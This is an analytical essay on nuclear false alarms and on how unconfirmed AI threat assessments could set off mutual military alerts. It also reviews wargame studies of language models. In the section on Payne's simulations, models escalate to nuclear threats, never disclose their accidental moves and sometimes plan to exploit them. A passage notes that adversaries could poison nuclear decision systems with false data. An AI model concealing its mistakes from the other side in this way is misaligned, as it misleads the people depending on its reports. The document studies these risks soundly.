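### November 1983: a general who did not answer

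In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. This time, Soviet forces raised their actual readiness. The *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989) is the best account of the American side. In it, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe and later head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described what he knew and when.

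On the morning of 5 November, Perroots read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November. Each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to all of them, at least 108 aircraft were standing by. One squadron had asked to fly without its jamming pods because the aircraft were unexpectedly hard to balance. His analysts thought this meant the squadron was loading weapons it had never loaded before, real ones meant for war.

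Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, who asked whether they should raise the readiness of their own forces. Perroots said the evidence did not justify raising it but that they should watch carefully, and nobody raised the real alert level.

Perroots did not have all the relevant information. According to a report the next month, a Soviet air army had also prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The Soviets had secretly grounded aircraft facing central Europe, and Western intelligence took about a week to notice, partly because a weekend and a Soviet holiday seemed to explain the lack of flights. Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given had he known all this.

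He ended by asking what would have happened if the Americans had started a precautionary alert instead of waiting. The KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky told the West after he defected in 1985 that analysts in Moscow had predicted a Western attack would come from a NATO alert stage called State Orange. On 5 November, NATO forces in the exercise were simulating that stage. A real American alert on top of the simulated one would have looked like the attack the analysts were expecting.

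#### Were the Soviets really afraid?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the intelligence agencies' work for the White House, investigated in 1990 after Perroots complained. Jones, Blanton and Harper published its long-secret report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). The Board had little doubt that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets. It listed details that may have added to their fear, such as American aircraft taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. It called the Soviet reaction unparalleled in scale, with helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Board judged Perroots's advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him how nervous the Soviets had become.

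The agencies had concluded the opposite in 1984, judging that the Soviets did not see a real danger of imminent war. They pointed out that only selected air units had gone on alert. A government that expected an attack would presumably have alerted far more. The Board replied that the analysts had never specified what precautions a frightened Soviet Union would take, so they couldn't know that these were too few. It also relied heavily on Gordievsky's information, which the analysts did not have in full in 1984. The *Editorial Note* by State Department historians, which reprints much of this argument, says the Soviet military unquestionably reacted differently than in earlier years, but the reason is still unclear.

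The historians' caution seems right. Perroots wrote that the exercise began on 3 November, while The National Interest dates it to 7 to 11 November, but the Soviet alert started before either date. Soviet commanders were preparing for an exercise they knew was coming, which fits both fear of a surprise attack and ordinary prudence.

The Soviet motive matters less for the theory of mutual alert than for the history. Soviet forces raised their real readiness because of an exercise that only simulated a Western alert, and they did so before it began. That suggests a *b* above zero, though they were reacting to something they expected rather than something they had seen. The American *a* was zero, so there was no second round. Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) credits Perroots with helping to avert nuclear war, which goes too far, since the Soviets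 might well have done no more than watch an American alert. By preventing that alert, he also prevented the one test that would have shown how they would respond. The CIA, replying to his memorandum, conceded that the episode could have had "serious escalatory consequences", according to the National Security Archive.

He stayed calm because his information was poor. Knowing more would have made an American alert more likely, even though better intelligence usually makes people safer. Knowing still more, including that many Soviet units had not moved, might have reassured him.

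### Why a Soviet alert was not a Soviet launch

The Pentagon official who would not rule out a "chain reaction" in 1980 was relying on Soviet safeguards. Podvig gives reasons to think these were better than the American ones in one respect.

In peacetime, the Soviet launch system physically could not carry out a launch order. Several things had to happen first:

1. The early-warning system raised an alarm, and officers at the General Staff's command centre checked it.
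2. The duty officer set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command. This enabled the channels that would carry a launch order but did not order a launch.
4. The General Staff waited for positive confirmation, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide not to.

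The Soviets might have let a single missile or explosion go unanswered, on the assumption that it was an accident. Planners accepted this delay because they thought they could still retaliate after an attack. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of the mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Commanders who think that is enough are under little pressure to launch their missiles before losing them.

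Soviet officers also had a healthy distrust of their equipment. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, but the others recognised the order as a mistake.

The same distrust helped on 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, when a satellite system reported that several American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false because he could not confirm it visually and a real attack would not start with so few missiles. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, and thinks officers would probably have recognised it as false even without Petrov, who is popularly credited with saving the world. At worst, Podvig argues, the leaders would have sent the preliminary command.

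#### The Norwegian rocket

Podvig is equally sceptical about the Russian alarm of 25 January 1995. Scientists had launched a research rocket from northern Norway towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than anything previously fired from the site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian early-warning radar detected it. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

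The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal for approving the preliminary command, to talk to his military leaders. Podvig doubts it. No disinterested person in a position to know has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals, and some evidence suggests that officials only demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Yeltsin also had reason to want to appear in command. Even if his story is true, there is no account of him issuing the preliminary command. Podvig also doesn't describe any Russian forces raising their readiness, so an American observer would have had no Russian alert to respond to.

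#### Where the sceptical case is weaker

The preliminary command gave a reserve command post authority to order a launch if the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding. It was a safeguard, but sending it as a precaution also removed an obstacle to launch, and Podvig says that the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. The National Security Archive describes it as "semi-automatic" and says it may have had minimal human safeguards. Podvig says that the Soviets discussed a fully automatic mode but never operated it, and that somebody would still have had to judge the situation. He has probably studied the Soviet documents more closely, though he admits that nobody knows how much freedom the reserve post had.

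His description also applies mainly to long-range missiles, but the alert during Able Archer involved fighter-bombers in East Germany and Poland. If the Board was right that crews were moving nuclear weapons to these units, a physical block on the missiles would not have stopped the crews from bringing the aircraft closer to use.

Moscow also never explained its procedure to Washington, and Podvig doubts that Americans would have believed it. The procedure's restraint could not reassure Americans who did not know about it, so an analyst who detected signs of a preliminary command would have had to guess whether a launch order would follow. From the early 1980s, the Soviets were preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way. They still meant to wait for the first explosions, but this plan left less time for reflection than the older one.

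### What the absence of a mutual alert proves

No false warning is known to have set off a mutual alert. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* calls SAC's decision to send crews to their aircraft on 3 June 1980 arguably reversible and without escalatory potential of its own. That is convincing for the engines the crews started, because Soviet intelligence would have struggled to detect them and they were shut off almost at once. It is less convincing for aircraft that took off, such as the President's command post in November 1979.

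In the newspaper article *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, Phillips, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the possibility that mistaken American preparations would provoke a Soviet launch "very real". Phillips relied partly on the number of warning conferences, more than 3,800 in eighteen months. In almost all of these cases, nothing moved that the Soviets could have seen, so the number doesn't support this claim. For the same reason, the lack of a Soviet reaction to thousands of conferences doesn't show that the system was safe.

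The relevant false warnings are those that led forces to move. Faults at NORAD did this to American forces three times, on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980. If an American alert had a one-in-two chance of raising Soviet readiness, the probability of three alerts without a reaction would be about 13%. If the chance were one in five, the probability would be 51%. Three alerts without a reaction therefore rule out very little. This reasoning also assumes that the Soviets noticed each alert and that the Americans would have noticed a response. The second assumption is doubtful, because during the Able Archer exercise in 1983 Western intelligence took a week to see that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, even though it was watching the exercise. It could easily have missed a modest Soviet reaction in the middle of a June night in 1980.

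Later false warnings add few cases. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that failures in the American warning system had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alert measures. Podvig lists similar Soviet false alarms. In January 1978 a commander showing off his radar to a visiting official ran training data that looked like an attack from China, and in March 1979 the system processed a test trajectory as a real American missile. Podvig reports that neither led to a launch procedure, and he describes no aircraft taking off. The record is good evidence that officers on both sides usually dismissed false warnings before doing anything visible, but it contains hardly any evidence about how the other side would respond to visible measures.

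Few false warnings are known from crises, when they would be more dangerous because both governments would already be inclined to react. At Volk Field in October 1962, interceptors had their engines running, but an officer in a car stopped them before they took off, so Soviet listeners had nothing to hear.

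## Acting on an AI assessment that is not yet confirmed

During the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, officers had to decide whether missiles were in the air. An AI system could give their successors a warning that is harder to check, such as that an adversary is preparing to attack. An AI assessment of an adversary's actions or intentions is provisional if no independent source has yet confirmed it. A provisional assessment may well be correct.

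A headquarters might receive any of these during a crisis:

- a map that software has built from satellite images, radar tracks and radio intercepts, showing missile launchers leaving their bases
- a language model's summary of several hundred intelligence reports, ending with the judgement that an attack is likely within days
- a recommendation to raise the bombers' readiness

An analyst can confirm the map with another photograph, ideally from a satellite whose images the software did not use. The summary is harder to confirm because it concerns a decision that the other side's leaders may not have made yet. Nobody can confirm a recommendation, so an officer can only check the evidence behind it. If one system produced all three from the same images, they count as a single warning.

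### Where armed forces use AI now

Most of the military AI that could produce such an assessment is used outside nuclear command. In an interview for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The Pentagon was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for analysis and planning in Iran. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, US forces also used AI to identify potential targets during the 2026 war against Iran, which made choosing targets much faster.

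Missile warning is changing more slowly. Agahi describes today's systems as semi-automated, with people still interpreting what the sensors detect. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile, so that operators would see fewer false tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. This software, which is still only planned, would produce provisional AI assessments in the full sense.

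Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, listed integrating AI alongside modernising nuclear command and control among the Pentagon's current tasks. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US arms control officials, discusses where AI "is starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning.

*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article in The New Republic that draws on government documents and contracting records, reports that AI is entering systems for predicting a nuclear launch before it happens. Military planners call action at this stage "left of launch". The article's tone is alarmed, but its claim is compatible with what Scharre and Depp said. Software that predicts a launch by monitoring launchers and radio traffic is an intelligence tool, and officials might not count it as part of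 nuclear operations, even though a commander could move bombers because of its prediction.

Missile defence may leave even less time for checking. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, telling senators in May 2026 that the planned Golden Dome missile shield "has an autonomous element to it". He hoped that an interceptor in space could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. In Marsh's 1985 timetable, satellites needed about two minutes just to report a probable launch point. Firing an interceptor is a use of force, not a precautionary step, but at that speed officers would have no time to confirm the warning with radar.

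### Would commanders act, and would anyone notice?

The comparison with 1980 holds only if commanders would take precautions because of a plausible AI output. The decision rule from the case for acting early suggests that they sometimes should. An AI assessment of a 5% chance of attack would justify a precaution if the harm from a false alarm is 100 on the scale used there, but not if it is 1,000.

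But the rule also depends on how much harm a delay would do. In June 1980, submarine-launched missiles could have destroyed SAC's bombers within minutes of launch, while a commander who reads that an attack is likely this week loses very little by checking for an hour. The case for acting at once is therefore weaker on any single day than it was in 1980, but the same question comes up again the next day. If there were a one-in-ten chance each day that some commander would order a visible step, the chance that one had done so would be 52% after a week and 77% after two.

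Commanders can also decline to act, as Perroots advised his commander to do in November 1983. But Perroots could question the analysts who had read the intercepts, while an officer who receives an AI summary of several hundred reports may have nobody to question.

Precautions against a slow threat are also easier to see than SAC's brief engine start in June 1980. A commander who expects an attack sometime this month would spread bombers over more airfields or send more submarines to sea, and keep them there. Nixon ordered measures of this kind in October 1969 and continued them for more than two weeks.

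The weakest step in the argument that precautions cause escalation is whether the adversary would read anything into them. The CIA found hardly any Soviet reaction to the American alert of 1969, and the Soviets did not answer the 1973 alert with one of their own. AI may make that record a poor guide. Soviet analysts had only scattered clues in 1969, and software that finds connections people miss would be good at putting such clues together. An adversary could also have a system like the one the Defense Innovation Unit wants. It would then be more likely than Moscow was in 1969 to notice a quiet American precaution, but not necessarily better at working out the reason for it.

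### A warning with no deadline

Sensors can quickly show whether a missile warning is real. Suppose an officer puts the chance of a real attack at 20%, and the radars would miss such an attack one time in a hundred. If the radars show nothing when the missiles should be in view, the chance falls to about 0.25%. If the missiles are real and the radars miss them, the officer will know within half an hour, when they land.

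A judgement about intentions has no such test. Suppose that an AI assessment gives a 20% chance that the adversary has decided to attack on some day in the next 30, and that each day is equally likely. After *d* quiet days, the chance that an attack is still coming is

0.2(1 − *d*/30) / (0.2(1 − *d*/30) + 0.8)

| Quiet days | Chance that an attack is still coming |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 7 | 16% |
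| 14 | 12% |
| 21 | 7% |
| 28 | 1.6% |

Four quiet weeks reassure the officer less than a few minutes of blank radar would. Even this limited reassurance is optimistic, because it assumes that the adversary will keep to a fixed deadline. An adversary who can postpone an attack could still be planning one on day 31.

If no attack follows a commander's precautions, the AI assessment may have been wrong, or the adversary may have seen the bombers disperse and given up. Either explanation is consistent with the lack of an attack. Officers who believe the precautions deterred the adversary will trust the next assessment more, even though the earlier one may have been wrong.

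The commander also has no clear signal for when to stop. On 6 June 1980 SAC was slow to release its crews even after a clear "no" from NORAD. An officer taking precautions against a possible attack next week gets no such answer. To end them, he has to accept a risk that his system still shows, and he will be blamed if he is wrong.

### When the adversary's answer looks like confirmation

An assessment is self-confirming when acting on it causes the behaviour later counted as evidence for it. A missile warning cannot easily be self-confirming, because starting a bomber's engines does not make missiles appear on radar. But starting the engines might lead the other side to prepare its forces, and analysts assessing its intentions could take those preparations as evidence that it plans to attack.

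Imagine two nuclear-armed neighbours, North and South, in a dispute over a strait. Each uses AI software to estimate the chance that the other is preparing an attack, and neither is. Both estimates start at 1.2%. The software treats an unusual movement of forces as nine times more likely if an attack is coming (90%) than if it is not (10%). The crisis then goes like this:

| Day | What happens | Whose estimate changes | Estimate if the software ignores its own side's moves | Estimate if it allows for them |
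|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South sends some missile launchers out for a drill | North's | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | North spreads its bombers over more airfields | South's | 10% | 1.4% |
| 3 | South sends out more launchers for safety | North's | 50% | 11% |
| 4 | North launches its airborne command posts | South's | 50% | 1.5% |
| 5 | South sends out the rest of its launchers | North's | 90% | 12% |
| 6 | North puts its bomber crews in their aircraft | South's | 90% | 1.7% |

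By day 5, North's officers have seen the estimate rise from 10% to 90%. They may responsibly ask for confirmation, but photographs from a second satellite will confirm only that the launchers have moved. South moved the later ones in response to North's bombers, so the photographs are not independent evidence of an attack, even though the second satellite had no part in the first assessment.

The last column shows how little the later moves should count. It assumes that a country planning to attack would respond to its rival's moves 90% of the time, and that a frightened country with no such plan would do so 80% of the time. Because these rates are so close, the response raises North's estimate only from 10% to 12%. To calculate this, the software needs a record of its own side's movements and of when the adversary could have seen them. But intelligence systems track foreign forces, and a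 commander may have good reasons to keep his own bombers' movements out of a database that many analysts can read.

The 80% is also an assumption, and the Cold War record does not support it. Based on 1969 and 1973, an analyst would expect a peaceful country not to respond to a precaution. If such a country would respond only 10% of the time, the alarming column is the right one, and a response is strong evidence of an attack. The danger in the example comes from not knowing how often peaceful countries respond, and there are too few cases to measure it.

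If only North used AI, the cycle could still continue, because South's officers might send out launchers after seeing North's bombers themselves. But they could also wait, as Perroots did. If they waited, North would detect no new movements, and its estimate would stay near 10% and slowly fall.

When both sides use AI, each side's software also raises its estimate of the chance of attack in response to the other's precautions, and an officer will find it harder to recommend waiting when the number on his screen has just gone from 10% to 50%. South can see North's bombers but not the estimate that led North to move them, so it cannot know that a drill started the sequence. The two systems could also make the same mistake if they came from similar models. Michael told the senators that China was copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.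 That was an accusation from a competitor, but copying could plausibly produce shared weaknesses.

Software could update both estimates within seconds, but launchers need hours to leave their bases. In a crisis like this one, that delay may be the most reliable protection against a rapid build-up.

An assessment can also appear to be confirmed even if the adversary does nothing. Suppose an analyst quotes Monday's AI summary in a report, another office repeats the report, and on Wednesday the language model reads both documents along with everything else. Its new summary may then cite three sources for a judgement that came from only one. People made this kind of mistake long before AI, and the Atlantic Command's mistaken report of submarine missiles on 3 June 1980 may have been an example.

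An enemy, or a third country that wanted the two sides to fight, could start the process deliberately by planting false data. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, many experts, including former military officials, have warned of this kind of "poisoning" in nuclear decision systems. In the example, one false report of launchers on day 1 would have been enough, because South's real launchers would have supplied the rest of the evidence.

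### The officers of June 1980 in front of a better screen

Podvig, who has studied both the June 1980 alarms and the Soviet ones, asks readers to imagine that the officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of random numbers. He points out that calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if its staff did not know how the software had produced the assessment.

A good AI display would remove most of the clues that made the officers disbelieve their screens. The software would merge the sensor readings into its picture, so officers might no longer look at them separately. If its designers had trained it on simulated attacks, any attack it showed would develop plausibly. Every post would see the same picture, because the system's purpose is to share one picture.

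In November 1979, several command posts saw the same realistic simulation of an attack, much as they might all see the same mistaken AI assessment. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon doubted it because they had their own lines to the sensors. Those lines would be just as useful alongside an AI display, provided that officers still watched them and the software did not filter the data first.

An AI system could also have done better than the people did, but only if it ran at SAC and compared NORAD's messages with the sensors' own data. The chip corrupted messages after NORAD had finished its analysis, so software at NORAD would have detected nothing wrong. At SAC, decent software would have found that the satellites and radars showed no missiles, and so given a very low probability that 2,020 were on their way. It might also have flagged that the false totals consisted almost entirely of 2s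 and 0s. SAC's duty officer could have compared the messages with the sensor data himself, but his instructions did not require it.

Podvig suspects that the technology matters less than the design of the command system and the assumptions behind it. An organisation that expects an attack at any minute will write its procedures accordingly, whatever technology it uses. This seems right about the klaxon, which SAC's procedures let the duty controller sound even when the data were ambiguous. It is less convincing about what followed, when officers held the President's aircraft on the ground, turned off the bombers' engines and ignored the second, larger set of false missiles because they no longer believed the warnings. A more persuasive display could have weakened that disbelief, and the rules would not have stopped them from going further.

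### How AI could make precautionary steps rarer

Commanders take precautionary steps because they do not yet know whether a warning is true, so finding out sooner should reduce the number of steps they take. Agahi describes several ways AI might help them find out sooner. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the recorded heat of known missiles, combine that result with data from other sensors, and spot odd patterns in a sensor's readings that point to an equipment fault. The last use addresses a real problem, since faulty equipment caused the June 1980 alarms.

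On both days in June, NORAD's denial came only a minute or two after SAC sounded its klaxon, so a trustworthy check that reached SAC slightly sooner would have kept the crews in their barracks.

However, the check would have to be independent of the warning. If one AI system raises an alarm and then reports that it is 95% confident, officers have received the same information twice. Speed would not have helped the Pacific Command either, since commanders there were responding to the conference rather than to the reported missiles.

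AI could also help analysts judge intentions, mainly by establishing what activity is normal. The Soviet analyst in the earlier example had to guess how common harmless alerts were during a crisis, and his conclusion depended on that guess. Software with ten years of data on the same bases could give him a better estimate, and might show, for instance, that launchers leave one base every autumn. This is probably the best argument for using AI in this kind of warning, but it applies best in quiet times, because a severe crisis has few precedents for the software to learn from.

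Better detection can also produce more alarms. Software that examined 1,000 patterns a day and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 would still raise about 36 false alarms a year, far more than the two or three that NORAD's spokesmen attributed to faulty equipment. The extra alarms would do little harm if the software also resolved each one within a minute, but most alarms about an adversary's intentions would take longer to resolve.

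Agahi similarly writes that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that deciding whether the launch is a threat takes political and military context the software may lack. The case for faster confirmation is therefore strong when the AI detects missiles in flight, but much weaker when it assesses an adversary's plans.

### What governments have promised about human control

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). India took a similar position at the UN in October 2026 (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls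 and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress stated that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards (*Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, in the AGORA database of AI laws). Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the decisions about using nuclear weapons. That reading is a little generous, because on early warning Congress mentions only opportunities to strengthen network security, in a non-binding passage. However, nothing in the section forbids an AI system from assessing a threat.

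In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next defence act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from choosing targets for one. The draft's general rules would make commanders responsible for "the use of force", which by definition excludes precautionary steps. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

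A separate bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand published, would apply more broadly, putting any Pentagon use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications into a "high-consequence" category. Early warning probably falls within that category, but an intelligence system that monitors an adversary's launchers might not.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which states adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), and such resolutions are not binding. The resolution also notes a pledge by France and Britain that covers both a decision and the information behind it. The Biden administration had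 taken a similar position, according to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024).

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it reach readiness steps? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Carrying out the President's decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | No |
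| France and Britain | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Partly, if an AI assessment informs a decision about nuclear weapons |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Partly, if the order passes through those systems |

None of these texts mentions readiness. The General Assembly came closest when it expressed concern that AI could shorten "action and response windows", but that concern was mainly about the decision to launch. It then asked nuclear-armed states to promise that AI would not start decisions on nuclear use by itself.

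Even the wider wording would not have prevented the crisis between North and South. People on both sides ordered every step, and none of them gave a machine any authority over a nuclear weapon. An officer who reads a number on a screen and sends crews to their aircraft satisfies a rule that a human must be in control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments still have to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. To cover precautionary steps, they would first have to extend the principle, which applies to the launch of a weapon but not to an alert that might come days before.

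## What experiments show about AI advice and military readiness

The argument that AI assessments could set off a mutual alert assumes that commanders would act on them and that the other side would respond. Researchers have tested similar behaviour by putting language models in charge of countries in simulated crises and by measuring how readily people accept AI advice. The models made nuclear threats in nearly every long simulation. But cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point rejected correct AI advice about eleven times as often as they followed wrong advice.

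The main experiments of 2026 offered no step that only protects forces, so they bear on precautionary alerts indirectly.

### Raising the stakes in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both chose at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

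The menu had 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Three of them resemble raising readiness:

- military posturing, meaning large exercises and the deployment of forces
- nuclear signalling, an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration
- nuclear posturing, which moves tactical nuclear weapons forward

General mobilisation appeared only as part of an all-out conventional war. A model could not send bomber crews to their aircraft or launch an airborne command post.

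At least one side reached the level of nuclear signalling in every game, and both did in 95% of games. These counts include sides that went further, so they do not show how often a model stopped at signalling. After a nuclear-level action, which includes signalling, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. That suggests a stronger reaction than the Soviets showed in 1969 or 1973, although the other 75% includes opponents who held steady.

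One game did look like a Cold War alert. GPT-5.2 played both sides in a dispute that tested the loyalty of allies, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns.

Payne's scoring explains part of the escalation. The side that chose the stronger action gained territory in proportion to the gap in strength, and a five-point lead won the game. A model that held back therefore lost territory whenever its rival did not. In about 650 choices, no model selected any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model chose was returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Real precautions bring no such reward. SAC, for example, gained nothing from the Soviet Union when it started its aircraft engines.

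GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of those without one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them, but the difference is worrying for missile warnings, which leave only a few minutes to respond.

### Moves that nobody intended

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being one to three steps stronger than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew when this had happened. Its opponent faced much the same problem as a Soviet officer would have faced in June 1980 if he had noticed the American alert.

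Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider disclosing their own accidents, but none told its opponent that a move had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the mistake instead. Opponents took the accidental moves as deliberate aggression.

This conclusion was often wrong. Payne's rates imply that about 105 of the roughly 650 actions went well beyond what the player had announced. If he counted accidental moves among them, as one of his examples suggests, accidents could explain up to four in ten. The models had no independent source to check, but a careful analyst would at least have allowed for an accident.

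### An attack warning that the models could not check

One of Payne's scenarios is close to a provisional assessment. The briefing says that intelligence agencies are highly confident the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike, possibly within hours, and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. But the background notes for one of the two countries rate its intelligence on the opponent as only moderately reliable.

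Claude identified the discrepancy. On its first turn against Gemini, it wrote that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent, and it returned its forces to their starting positions. Three turns later, it wrote that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning" and de-escalated again. It later threatened overwhelming retaliation and won the game.

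In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a "final nuclear warning" three turns in a row, and Gemini responded on turn 4 by choosing all-out nuclear war. The most extreme action GPT-5.2 chose in this scenario was another final warning, which an accident in the game turned into a full nuclear attack.

The models differed in how cautiously they treated the same unconfirmed warning. But Payne ran this scenario only a few times and had no version with confirmed intelligence, so it is impossible to tell how much the lack of confirmation added to their caution. The models could threaten, strike or hold back, but they could not protect their bombers while waiting for better evidence, as SAC did in 1980.

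### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, asked eight models for advice on one decision at a time. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese systems. Of the 151 scenarios, 76 were about crises that might escalate. In each crisis, the model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which nuclear-armed state was making the decision, asked every version five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

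Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. This seems to contradict Payne, who also tested GPT-5.2 and found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games.

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 choices, so a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to at least one nuclear strike in nearly half of all games. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring and the pressure that builds over a long game.

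The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once can't know whether he would get the same advice a minute later. Asking again is an easy way to check, though matching answers from one system would still not count as confirmation.

The results also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But if analysts used such a model to predict an adversary's behaviour, how it portrayed that country would affect how threatening an ordinary alert looked.

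This benchmark also has no options for readiness steps, private signals or requests for more information. The researchers drew its options from dispute data that include displays of force, a level between threats and the use of force that covers alerts and mobilisation, but they left that level out. When they reran a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. In those answers, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

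### What has changed since 2024

This line of work began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models of the GPT-4 generation each controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict.

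Later papers emphasise different parts of the result. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models escalated and that arms races began even from the neutral start. Jensen and colleagues report that most models escalated and that some fell into arms races, which only rarely led to nuclear use. The arms races from a neutral start are most relevant here, because they suggest that the models reacted to each other's strength when nobody had attacked. But building up forces is slower than an alert and harder to reverse.

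Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. According to Payne, the models also could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The comparison with experts is valuable because the studies by Payne and by Jensen's team had no human players, so they cannot show whether officers would have done better.

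Newer work shows large differences in how readily AI models escalate. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost every one it played against another model. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

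### People who receive AI advice

People in a headquarters might trust an AI system's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is good.

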